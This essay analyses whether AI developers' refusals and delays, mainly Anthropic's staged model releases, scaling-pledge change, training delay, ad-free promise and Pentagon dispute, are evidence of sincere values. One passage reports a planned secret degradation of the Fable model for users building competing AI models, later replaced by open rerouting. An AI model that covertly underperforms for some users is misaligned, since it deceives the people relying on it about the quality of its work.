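The commercial explanation could be true even if the danger was real. Many of the launch partners were large potential customers, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, already sold access to Claude through their cloud services. Giving such companies early access to the most capable model is good for business. It was also a sensible way to protect the public, because these companies maintain software that billions of people use.

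The explanations do make some different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Access goes first to those who can repair software, and general release waits for safeguards | Glasswing chose participants partly by the software they maintain, and Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked |
| Shortage of capacity | General release follows the opening of new data centres, and heavy users of other models face limits too | Access widened in June, but outsiders can't see how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April |
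| Commercial positioning | Access goes first to valuable customers, and general release comes before competitors catch up | Many early participants were valuable customers, and Fable came out when Anthropic thought competitors might need another 6 to 12 months |

Anthropic said in June that many other companies might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. A profit-seeking company would want to start selling its own model before then, but so would a sincere one that had finished its safeguards and saw no further reason to wait.

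Anthropic's internal records could settle more of this. If its March plans showed enough chips for a general launch in April, a shortage of capacity couldn't explain the delay. If they showed that a launch was impossible before June, the security argument may have been sincere, but Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by acting on it. Records of the requirements the safeguards had to meet before Fable could go on sale would also help, particularly if staff wrote them before they knew the launch date.

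Thompson sympathises with people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but he found Fable so much better than other models that he could accept the case for a cautious release. His experience makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company seeking only profit would also have reasons to delay a dangerous model. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals in its first week on sale, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers.

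If 80% of sincere companies and 50% of profit-seeking ones would have held Mythos back for two months, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. An observer who had thought the company 50% likely to be sincere would raise that to about 62%.

### When safety is also good for business

Thompson argues more broadly that AI developers have a commercial need to deal directly with users, because models that customers can easily swap will earn little. He says developers also need data about how people use their products to train better models, and that they benefit from restricting what competitors can do. He argues that Anthropic has pursued all three while giving safety as its reason.

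Two of Thompson's examples come from the launch of Fable. Anthropic announced that it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised not to keep records for. It said it needed the records to prevent jailbreaks and wouldn't train on them, but Thompson expects it eventually will. Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly less effective for anyone using it to develop advanced language models. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it switched to openly passing such requests to an older model.

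Thompson thinks Anthropic's safety arguments work because the company really believes them, and he calls the match between its beliefs and its commercial interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares Anthropic with Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He worries that people who are convinced of their own good intentions may justify almost anything.

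If he is right, outsiders can learn very little about Anthropic's values from most of its safety decisions, so the decisions where safety and profit conflict are more important as evidence. His argument doesn't show that such decisions never happen.

One of Thompson's own examples may be such a case. He wrote in June that Anthropic would probably start training on the stored data if the new policy didn't drive away many customers. By October, Mowshowitz was listing the policy among the reasons Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic may still benefit later if it uses the data, but the policy seems to have hurt sales in the short run, so the coincidence isn't as perfect as Thompson suggests.

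The secret limit on Fable fits his argument much better. It would have affected few customers, and most of those were developing models that might compete with Anthropic's. The benefit of harming a rival, *h*, was therefore probably larger than the lost revenue. Even if Anthropic's leaders sincerely worried about reckless competitors, the decision would not be evidence that they did.

### The pledge to pause

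Anthropic had once promised to hold models back under conditions set in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels according to how much harm they could do and specified the safeguards each level required. If its models became more dangerous faster than it could build those safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until it caught up.

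With this policy, Anthropic tried to tie its own hands, to use CSET's term, but doing so required little sacrifice in 2023 because no model was then close to the most dangerous levels. From October 2024, the policy also included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without adequate protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk.

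Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of the pledge on 24 February 2026, the same week the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum over the military use of Claude. The new policy sets public goals for safety work and requires regular risk reports. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

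Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that measuring dangerous abilities was less exact than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had shown less interest in regulation than the company had expected in 2023. And it thought a single company might be unable to meet some requirements for the most dangerous models, such as security strong enough to stop a determined state from stealing them.

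Critics replied that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when competitors keep going. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a company that pauses only when pausing won't put it at a disadvantage isn't giving up much. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

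Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. Kaplan argues that pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer, and he may well be right. If so, a sincere company that only wanted to reduce risk could drop the pledge without changing its values. The critics are concerned with what outsiders can predict. In 2023, outsiders could reasonably think that Anthropic would stop at a certain point even if doing so badly hurt the company. Since February 2026, they have had much less reason to think so.

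A profit-seeking company would have had the same reasons to drop the pledge, plus the money it would save, and it could have given Kaplan's explanation word for word. If 65% of sincere companies and 90% of profit-seeking ones would have dropped it under the same pressure, the likelihood ratio is 0.72, which would lower an observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 42%. Anthropic announced and explained the change, whereas Google never mentioned weapons when it removed its ban on them. That counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but an honest company can still give up its principles for little in return.

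### The delay of November 2026

Although Anthropic had loosened the pledge, it delayed a model nine months later. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's *alignment*, how well it follows human intentions and values, and to make its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, harder to steal.

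This was separate from Anthropic's decision to pause model releases, though some news reports described it as a release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its *misuse classifiers*, the software that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

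The release pause probably costs more in the short run, because it holds back models that Anthropic could sell now. But Amodei didn't say how long the pause would last or which launches it had postponed, so outsiders can't estimate the cost.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the training delay on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computing power for the later stages of training, in which case it would have had a gap in its schedule anyway and given up nothing by delaying. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly.

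EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company said it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect model weights from theft. This may well be the same delay. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so the claim is somewhat better evidence than one in an essay. But the statement can be true and still leave out that the schedule had room for a delay.

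Suppose the delay was real and Anthropic will sell its next model six weeks later because of it. According to Mowshowitz, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, the delay would reduce revenue by about $775 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers or improve existing models. The loss would be larger if some customers moved to a competitor permanently.

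Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei described the earlier transfers as indefinite. If the transfers last, they could set Anthropic back more than the delay does, because those employees would otherwise have worked on every future model. They could also attract less attention than a pause, which would make them better evidence. But outsiders will have trouble checking in a year whether the staff are still in their new jobs.

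### What Anthropic could expect in return

Anthropic had good reasons to want to look cautious in November. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, according to Nolan, and a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Voters had just punished the AI industry in the midterm elections, and the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives planned to make regulation a priority. Amodei writes that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes appeal to customers and journalists too.

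The reward that attracted the most attention, a rise in Anthropic's share price, was harder to foresee. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that this added about $190 billion to the company's value. That is more than 200 times the $775 million estimated above.

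But the delay probably caused only part of the rise. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and 정 thinks some buyers were looking for a bargain. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% on the same day. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors. If the prospectus described the same delay, investors could have read about it at least 11 days earlier.

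More importantly, Anthropic had to decide before it could see how the market would react. Investors often sell a company's shares when it postpones a product, and the prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and revenue growth. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected to profit from the delay. It would be stronger evidence of that motive in a second delay, since any AI company can now see that investors may not mind.

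The unusual amount of criticism makes the decision weaker evidence of the company's values than its cost alone would suggest. If 60% of sincere companies and 35% of profit-seeking ones would have delayed the run for six weeks, the likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity is about 1.7.

### A large sacrifice with a small effect

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The slowdown is so much shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

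Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast because Amodei was describing how much of its lead Anthropic was risking, while Lifland was describing how much later dangerous AI would arrive.

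A company's sacrifice is evidence of its values if it exceeds the reward the company expected, but the effect of the decision matters more for judging whether it did any good. The two can differ greatly in size. A company that destroyed a model worth $1 billion a day before a competitor released an equally good one would protect nobody, while a company that fixed a serious security hole in an afternoon might prevent a disaster and give up very little.

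The effect can still be indirect evidence of values, because a company that cares about a result should look for efficient ways to achieve it. If Anthropic's main aim had been to postpone dangerous AI, an expensive delay that postponed it by 2 or 3 days would have been an odd choice. But its stated aims were better security and alignment. Outsiders judging it by those aims would need to know how much harder the weights are to steal in January than they were in November, which Lifland's forecast doesn't cover.

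Anthropic also announced a step that sounds smaller but could slow AI progress more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland predicts that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic accepts the 14-day delay again with each new model rather than all at once, and it has made the practice easy to stop by calling it an experiment.

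In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei was worried about the speed of AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The offering went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. Six weeks of training was therefore far from the largest sacrifice available, but that doesn't show it was insincere. Someone can be willing to give up hundreds of millions of dollars for safety but not a hundred times as much.

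### Slowing down alone

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic gave investors a less ambitious account of its plans. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept independent evaluators inside its offices whatever others do, but will slow down in other ways only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to its competitors if it failed.

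Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate both its competitiveness and its restraint. Investors want to hear that a company will compete hard, while the safety researchers and politicians who read Amodei's essays want to hear that it will show restraint. Legal liability makes the prospectus more trustworthy about facts such as past delays. It is a weaker check on statements about how Anthropic would respond to a future danger, because a company can honestly say that it has no plan to slow down alone and later decide to do so. The prospectus also gave investors some warning that Anthropic might not always maximise profit, because it told them that a public benefit corporation must balance their financial interests against its mission.

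The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone for a short time. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that it won't do so for long, which fits the condition in its new scaling policy that it must be ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than outsiders realise.

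A sincere company could have good reasons for not stopping alone. One LessWrong commenter gave an example in which Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. By their estimate, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if a competitor took their place. People with those beliefs should keep going, even if they would happily give up their fortunes to make AI safe.

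But a company that only wanted to win would also keep going, and would say that it was safer than its competitors. Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally therefore reveals little about its values. The length of the current delay may reveal more. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. By then much of the publicity would have faded, and each further week could let a competitor move ahead, so a profit-seeking company would have less reason to extend the delay than it had to announce the first six weeks.

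## Advertising and adult content: refusals used to win customers

In February 2026, nine months before it delayed its next model, Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicise the promise. Sam Altman had similarly promoted OpenAI in August 2025, when he cited the lack of a sexualised chatbot in ChatGPT as an example of the company putting the world's interests ahead of winning. A company that advertises its own refusal evidently expects to gain from it, so an outsider should check whether it gained more than it gave up.

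### The promise and its exceptions

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic responded on 4 February with a blog post, *Claude is a space to think*, which promised that "Claude will remain ad-free". The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and "third-party product placements our users did not ask for".

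Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits. One that earned money from advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell, and the user might not be able to tell whether a recommendation was meant to help them or to make a sale. Anthropic also objected to ads clearly separated from the assistant's answers, because they would give it an incentive to keep people in the chat longer. It conceded that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but argued that companies tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it.

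Anthropic has promised to explain a change of policy, but not to avoid one. It wrote that it would be transparent about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach".

The post also allows Claude to help people compare and buy products as long as the user starts the process, and it doesn't mention commissions. If a hotel paid Anthropic 10% of every booking, Anthropic would earn more whenever Claude recommended that hotel, even though the user had asked for a hotel and seen no advertisement. This would conflict with Anthropic's stated wish that Claude's only incentive be to give a helpful answer, but it's unclear whether it would break the promise.

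The promise still held in late 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising tier or sponsored answers in Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing. The trade publication Programmatic Spain, in *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* (2026), also reports that Anthropic still rules out ads, but thinks the listing and the company's large spending commitments could make that refusal harder to maintain.

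### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Subscriptions, including those sold to companies, brought in 17% of its revenue in 2025 and 20% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus. Individual subscribers therefore accounted for less than a fifth of revenue. Nearly all non-subscription revenue came from customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses. Anthropic records the computing cost of free use as a sales and marketing expense, because people who try Claude at home may persuade their employers to buy it.

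OpenAI depends much more on consumers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from ordinary people using ChatGPT, and that only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the other 95%.

By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year from more than 1 billion weekly users, or a little under $1 per user a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though the last figure may reflect a brief shopping peak. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About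 $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads made up 4% to 6% of it.

Anthropic's filing doesn't include the number of people who use Claude. If ads would have reached 50 million people a week, which is a guess, and brought in $1 to $3 a year from each, Anthropic gave up $50 million to $150 million a year. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when it made the promise, was $4.7 billion, an annual rate of about $19 billion.

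| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from consumers | Under 20% | About 70% |
| Advertising income per year | $50 million to $150 million forgone (estimate) | $2 billion to $3 billion earned |
| Advertising as a share of revenue | 0.3% to 0.8% | 4% to 6% |

Refusing ads probably cost Anthropic less than this, because selling them would have meant hiring a sales force and building an advertising system for a fairly small audience. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

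These figures leave out growth, which is reasonable because the promise lets Anthropic reconsider. In February it gave up only the ad income it could have earned before any change of mind. If Claude had 500 million users in five years and advertisers paid $10 a year for each, ads would bring in $5 billion a year, and Anthropic kept the option of earning that money.

### What the commercials brought in

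Anthropic made four commercials and ran two of them during the Super Bowl on 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In one, a man asks a chatbot for advice on improving himself and it steers him towards insoles that would make him taller.

Altman called the campaign dishonest and wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" (Fortune, 2026). He had a point, because OpenAI had said it would label its ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, whereas the commercials showed a chatbot slipping ads into its advice. Most viewers would recognise this as satire, but some could easily have been misled about OpenAI's plans.

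The French bank BNP Paribas found that visits to Claude's site rose 6.5% after the game and daily users rose 11%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*, which quotes CNBC. Daily users rose 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Google's Gemini. Both had also advertised during the game, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*, so Claude's larger gain was probably due in part to its ad's message or its small starting audience.

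ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* cites estimates from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app downloads. Claude's average daily downloads in the United States rose 32%, from 37,400 in the three days before the Super Bowl to 49,200 in the three days starting on game day. The article also reports that Claude climbed from 41st to 7th in Apple's American app chart. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude reached first place only after the Pentagon dispute.

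The rise looks much larger over a longer period. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) estimates that daily downloads rose from about 62,000 in mid-January to 116,000 when Anthropic began teasing the campaign, and peaked at 225,000 on 17 February. Most rival apps lost downloads during the week of the game. But Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early February, and nobody can say how many new users came for the model rather than the promise.

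Appfigures estimated that the app's daily revenue rose from $270,000 to $545,000 over roughly the same period. If that increase had lasted, it would have brought in an extra $100 million a year, about as much as the advertising income Anthropic was giving up.

Anthropic couldn't have known these results in advance, but it bought airtime during the game that cost roughly $8 million to $10 million per thirty seconds, according to AI CERTs' *Super Bowl Spike Shows AI Platform Marketing Power*. A company wouldn't normally pay that much to announce a policy unless it expected the publicity to be worth more.

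### A promise that either kind of company would make

Many customers who find ads annoying will prefer a chatbot without them, whether or not they trust Anthropic's motives for leaving them out. The marketing professor Scott Galloway told Fortune that the promise was also a classic brand strategy, because OpenAI needed advertising to meet its growth targets and couldn't easily respond. In the refusal model, the appeal to customers and the pressure on OpenAI both belong in *h*, the part of the gain that doesn't depend on whether observers think the company is sincere.

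Suppose ads in Claude would earn $100 million, *h* is $50 million, and full belief in Anthropic's sincerity is worth $200 million. If observers start out 30% confident that Anthropic is sincere, a profit-seeking company could expect $50 million + 0.3 × $200 million = $110 million from the promise, even if the promise changed nobody's opinion of the company. That is more than the $100 million it would give up, so it would make the promise too.

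The same promise from OpenAI would have been much stronger evidence. It would have cost $2 billion or more a year at the rate ChatGPT's ads had reached by late 2026. Even if OpenAI's bigger audience had made every benefit ten times as large, the benefits would have totaled only $1.1 billion, so a profit-seeking company in its position would have chosen the ads.

If 95% of sincere companies and 85% of profit-seeking ones would have made the promise in Anthropic's place, the likelihood ratio is 1.12. An observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic was sincere should move to 53%.

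### Advertising as a last resort

Altman once sounded much like Anthropic on advertising. At Harvard in May 2024, he called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. By mid-2025 he said he wasn't totally against it, and about six months later OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave up nothing by making the 2024 remark. It had no advertising business, and the phrase "last resort" allowed for ads if other sources of money fell short. When OpenAI turned to advertising, investors were still offering it tens of billions of dollars, so it had other options, and it's doubtful that those sources had fallen short.

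But selling ads is also weak evidence that OpenAI lacks principles. OpenAI argues that advertising helps it offer ChatGPT free to people who can't or won't pay, and Altman replied to the commercials by saying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Someone could accept ads out of sincere concern for access to AI, or might sincerely dislike ads but accept them if refusing cost billions of dollars a year.

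If 80% of sincere companies and 95% of profit-seeking ones would have introduced ads in OpenAI's position, the ratio is 0.84, which lowers an observer's estimated probability that OpenAI is sincere from 50% to 46%. On these guesses, an observer who started at 50% for both companies would end up with estimates only seven percentage points apart after seeing their decisions about ads, even though the commercials presented the companies as opposites.

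### The sexualised chatbot

In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He answered that "we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet". Elon Musk's company xAI had released a flirtatious animated companion the month before, so the remark also compared OpenAI favorably with a competitor.

Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults", a phrase also quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Anyone who had taken his August answer to Abram as a sign that OpenAI wouldn't sell sexual content would have been wrong within ten weeks. The announcement didn't strictly contradict that answer, because he had said "yet" and may have objected only to an avatar designed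 to keep lonely people talking, which is different from written erotica.

OpenAI postponed the feature from December to early 2026, postponed it again, and in March shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes several problems. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that engineers had trouble filtering out. One adviser warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach", at a time when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the feature had anything to do with the company's mission.

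The software meant to keep children out of ChatGPT's adult content mistook about 10% of minors for adults. If ChatGPT had 50 million users who were minors (a hypothetical number), that would be about 5 million children.

OpenAI said it stopped because it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This is an ethical reason, so the decision counts as a refusal, at least for now. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

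The refusal is weak evidence of OpenAI's values, because the feature had become a bad business risk. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". If, for example, adult content brought in $300 million a year but carried a 20% chance each year of a scandal costing $2 billion, OpenAI could expect to lose $100 million a year by offering it. A company would refuse on those terms whether it had sincere objections or cared only about profit. Some of OpenAI's staff and advisers seem to have had sincere objections, but outsiders can't tell whether those would have stopped the company from launching a more profitable product.

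The feature's low value also undermines Altman's original example. If sexual content was worth little to OpenAI, the company gave up little by leaving it out of ChatGPT in 2025, and observers could have discounted his answer even before the reversal.

### Revealing values and creating an incentive

A promise can change what a company does later even if it is no evidence of the company's values. Suppose Anthropic cared only about profit, and ads in Claude would earn $100 million a year but drive away customers worth $40 million. Without a promise, it would add the ads and gain $60 million. But after mocking ads on national television, it would also face ridicule and lose customers who no longer believed its other promises. If that raised the loss to $250 million, it would not add the ads.

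Observers in this example still don't know whether Anthropic is sincere, because sincere and insincere companies would both have made the promise. But they have better reason to expect Claude to stay free of ads. This is the advantage of what CSET calls tying hands, and it helps someone who wants to discuss a medical problem with Claude and doesn't much care why Anthropic keeps advertisers away.

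A company can also reveal its values without committing to future refusals. This happens when it quietly refuses a contract and the refusal later becomes public.

The Super Bowl campaign probably made the promise more binding. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that heavy advertising can be a sign of a good product, because the expense pays off only if customers come back. Anthropic would have wasted much of what it spent on the campaign if it had attracted people with an ad-free chatbot and then added ads a few months later. The campaign is therefore some evidence that Anthropic had no plan to add ads in the near future.

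OpenAI would also have a strong reason to publicise a reversal, and users would notice ads in Claude within hours. A commission on hotel bookings would be harder to detect, so the promise gives Anthropic less reason to avoid one. The exit clause weakens the promise further, because a company may lose fewer customers if it has warned them that it might change its mind and then explains why it did.

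Altman also committed OpenAI a little when he replied to the commercials. If advertisers ever begin to influence ChatGPT's answers, journalists can quote his statement that OpenAI would obviously never allow this. So the campaign may have made both companies' chatbots more trustworthy, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

This kind of incentive works only until ads become valuable enough. In the example, a profit-seeking company would break the promise once ads were worth more than $250 million a year. A sincere company willing to give up another $200 million to avoid ads would keep the promise until they were worth $450 million. Observers could tell the two companies apart when ads were worth an amount between those figures, because only the sincere company would still keep the promise. So Anthropic's promise could become good evidence of its values if the company keeps it after ads in Claude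 have become much more valuable.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that the cost of running chatbots will eventually push Anthropic towards advertising, and says consumers have little reason to trust its promise not to carry ads after seeing Altman change his position. But Anthropic's promise is more binding than Altman's 2024 remark, which was an answer at a university event that he could abandon without much embarrassment. Anthropic made its promise in writing and spent millions of dollars publicizing it, so it would have more to lose by going back on its word, even if it were no more principled than OpenAI.

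OpenAI's position on adult content is much less binding. The company has said only that it will do more research before it decides, so it could launch the feature next year without breaking a promise. The error rate of its age checks and the progress of the lawsuits are better guides to whether it will launch than Altman's remarks.

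## The Pentagon dispute: what Anthropic refused and what it stood to lose

Keeping ads out of Claude cost Anthropic little and was likely to win it customers. Three weeks after making that promise, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon, a customer, use Claude for any lawful purpose, even though the Pentagon had threatened to cut Anthropic off from much of its other business. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

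Much of the public evidence comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over what the government did next. Lin treated most of the facts as undisputed, meaning the government didn't contest them in that case. Many of them rest on declarations by Anthropic's own staff.

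### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary users. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon later disputed.

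In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exceptions. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

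Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He said he would also stop the company from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

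Amodei published his answer on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

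Even then the two sides kept talking. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported the resumed talks a day later. The talks produced no agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Three possible losses

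The $200 million contract was the smallest of the losses Anthropic faced. It was worth at most $100 million a year, when the company's annualized revenue was about $19 billion. About seven of the contract's 24 months had passed, so if the Pentagon was spending evenly, at most $140 million remained. Before the deadline, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* that Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract.

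Anthropic also earned money from defence contractors that built Claude into products and services for the military. In a court declaration, its finance chief estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in Pentagon-related revenue were at risk in 2026. If the government's measures took full effect, Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from these contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

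Third, Anthropic could lose business from customers whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its invoices. It also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which work for the military and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

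| Possible loss | Size | What Anthropic could foresee on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Up to $100 million a year | Very likely if it refused |
| Pentagon-related revenue, including the contract | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | Likely, because Hegseth had threatened it directly |
| Revenue from other customers | Billions of dollars in 2026 | Possible, but Anthropic had reasons to doubt it |

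### What Anthropic could foresee

Hegseth's threat on 24 February explicitly covered the first two losses. It also covered part of the third, because "anyone affiliated" with the Pentagon could include most large American companies. O'Brien and Toropin reported before the deadline that the label could derail Anthropic's partnerships with other businesses.

Anthropic also had reasons to think that Hegseth was bluffing. By its account, no American company had ever received the label. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Hegseth had no legal power to order the wider boycott, as the government's lawyers later conceded. Anthropic's lawyers could have worked this out in February. But customers can leave faster than a court can act, and some would avoid a company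 that the president was attacking, regardless of the law.

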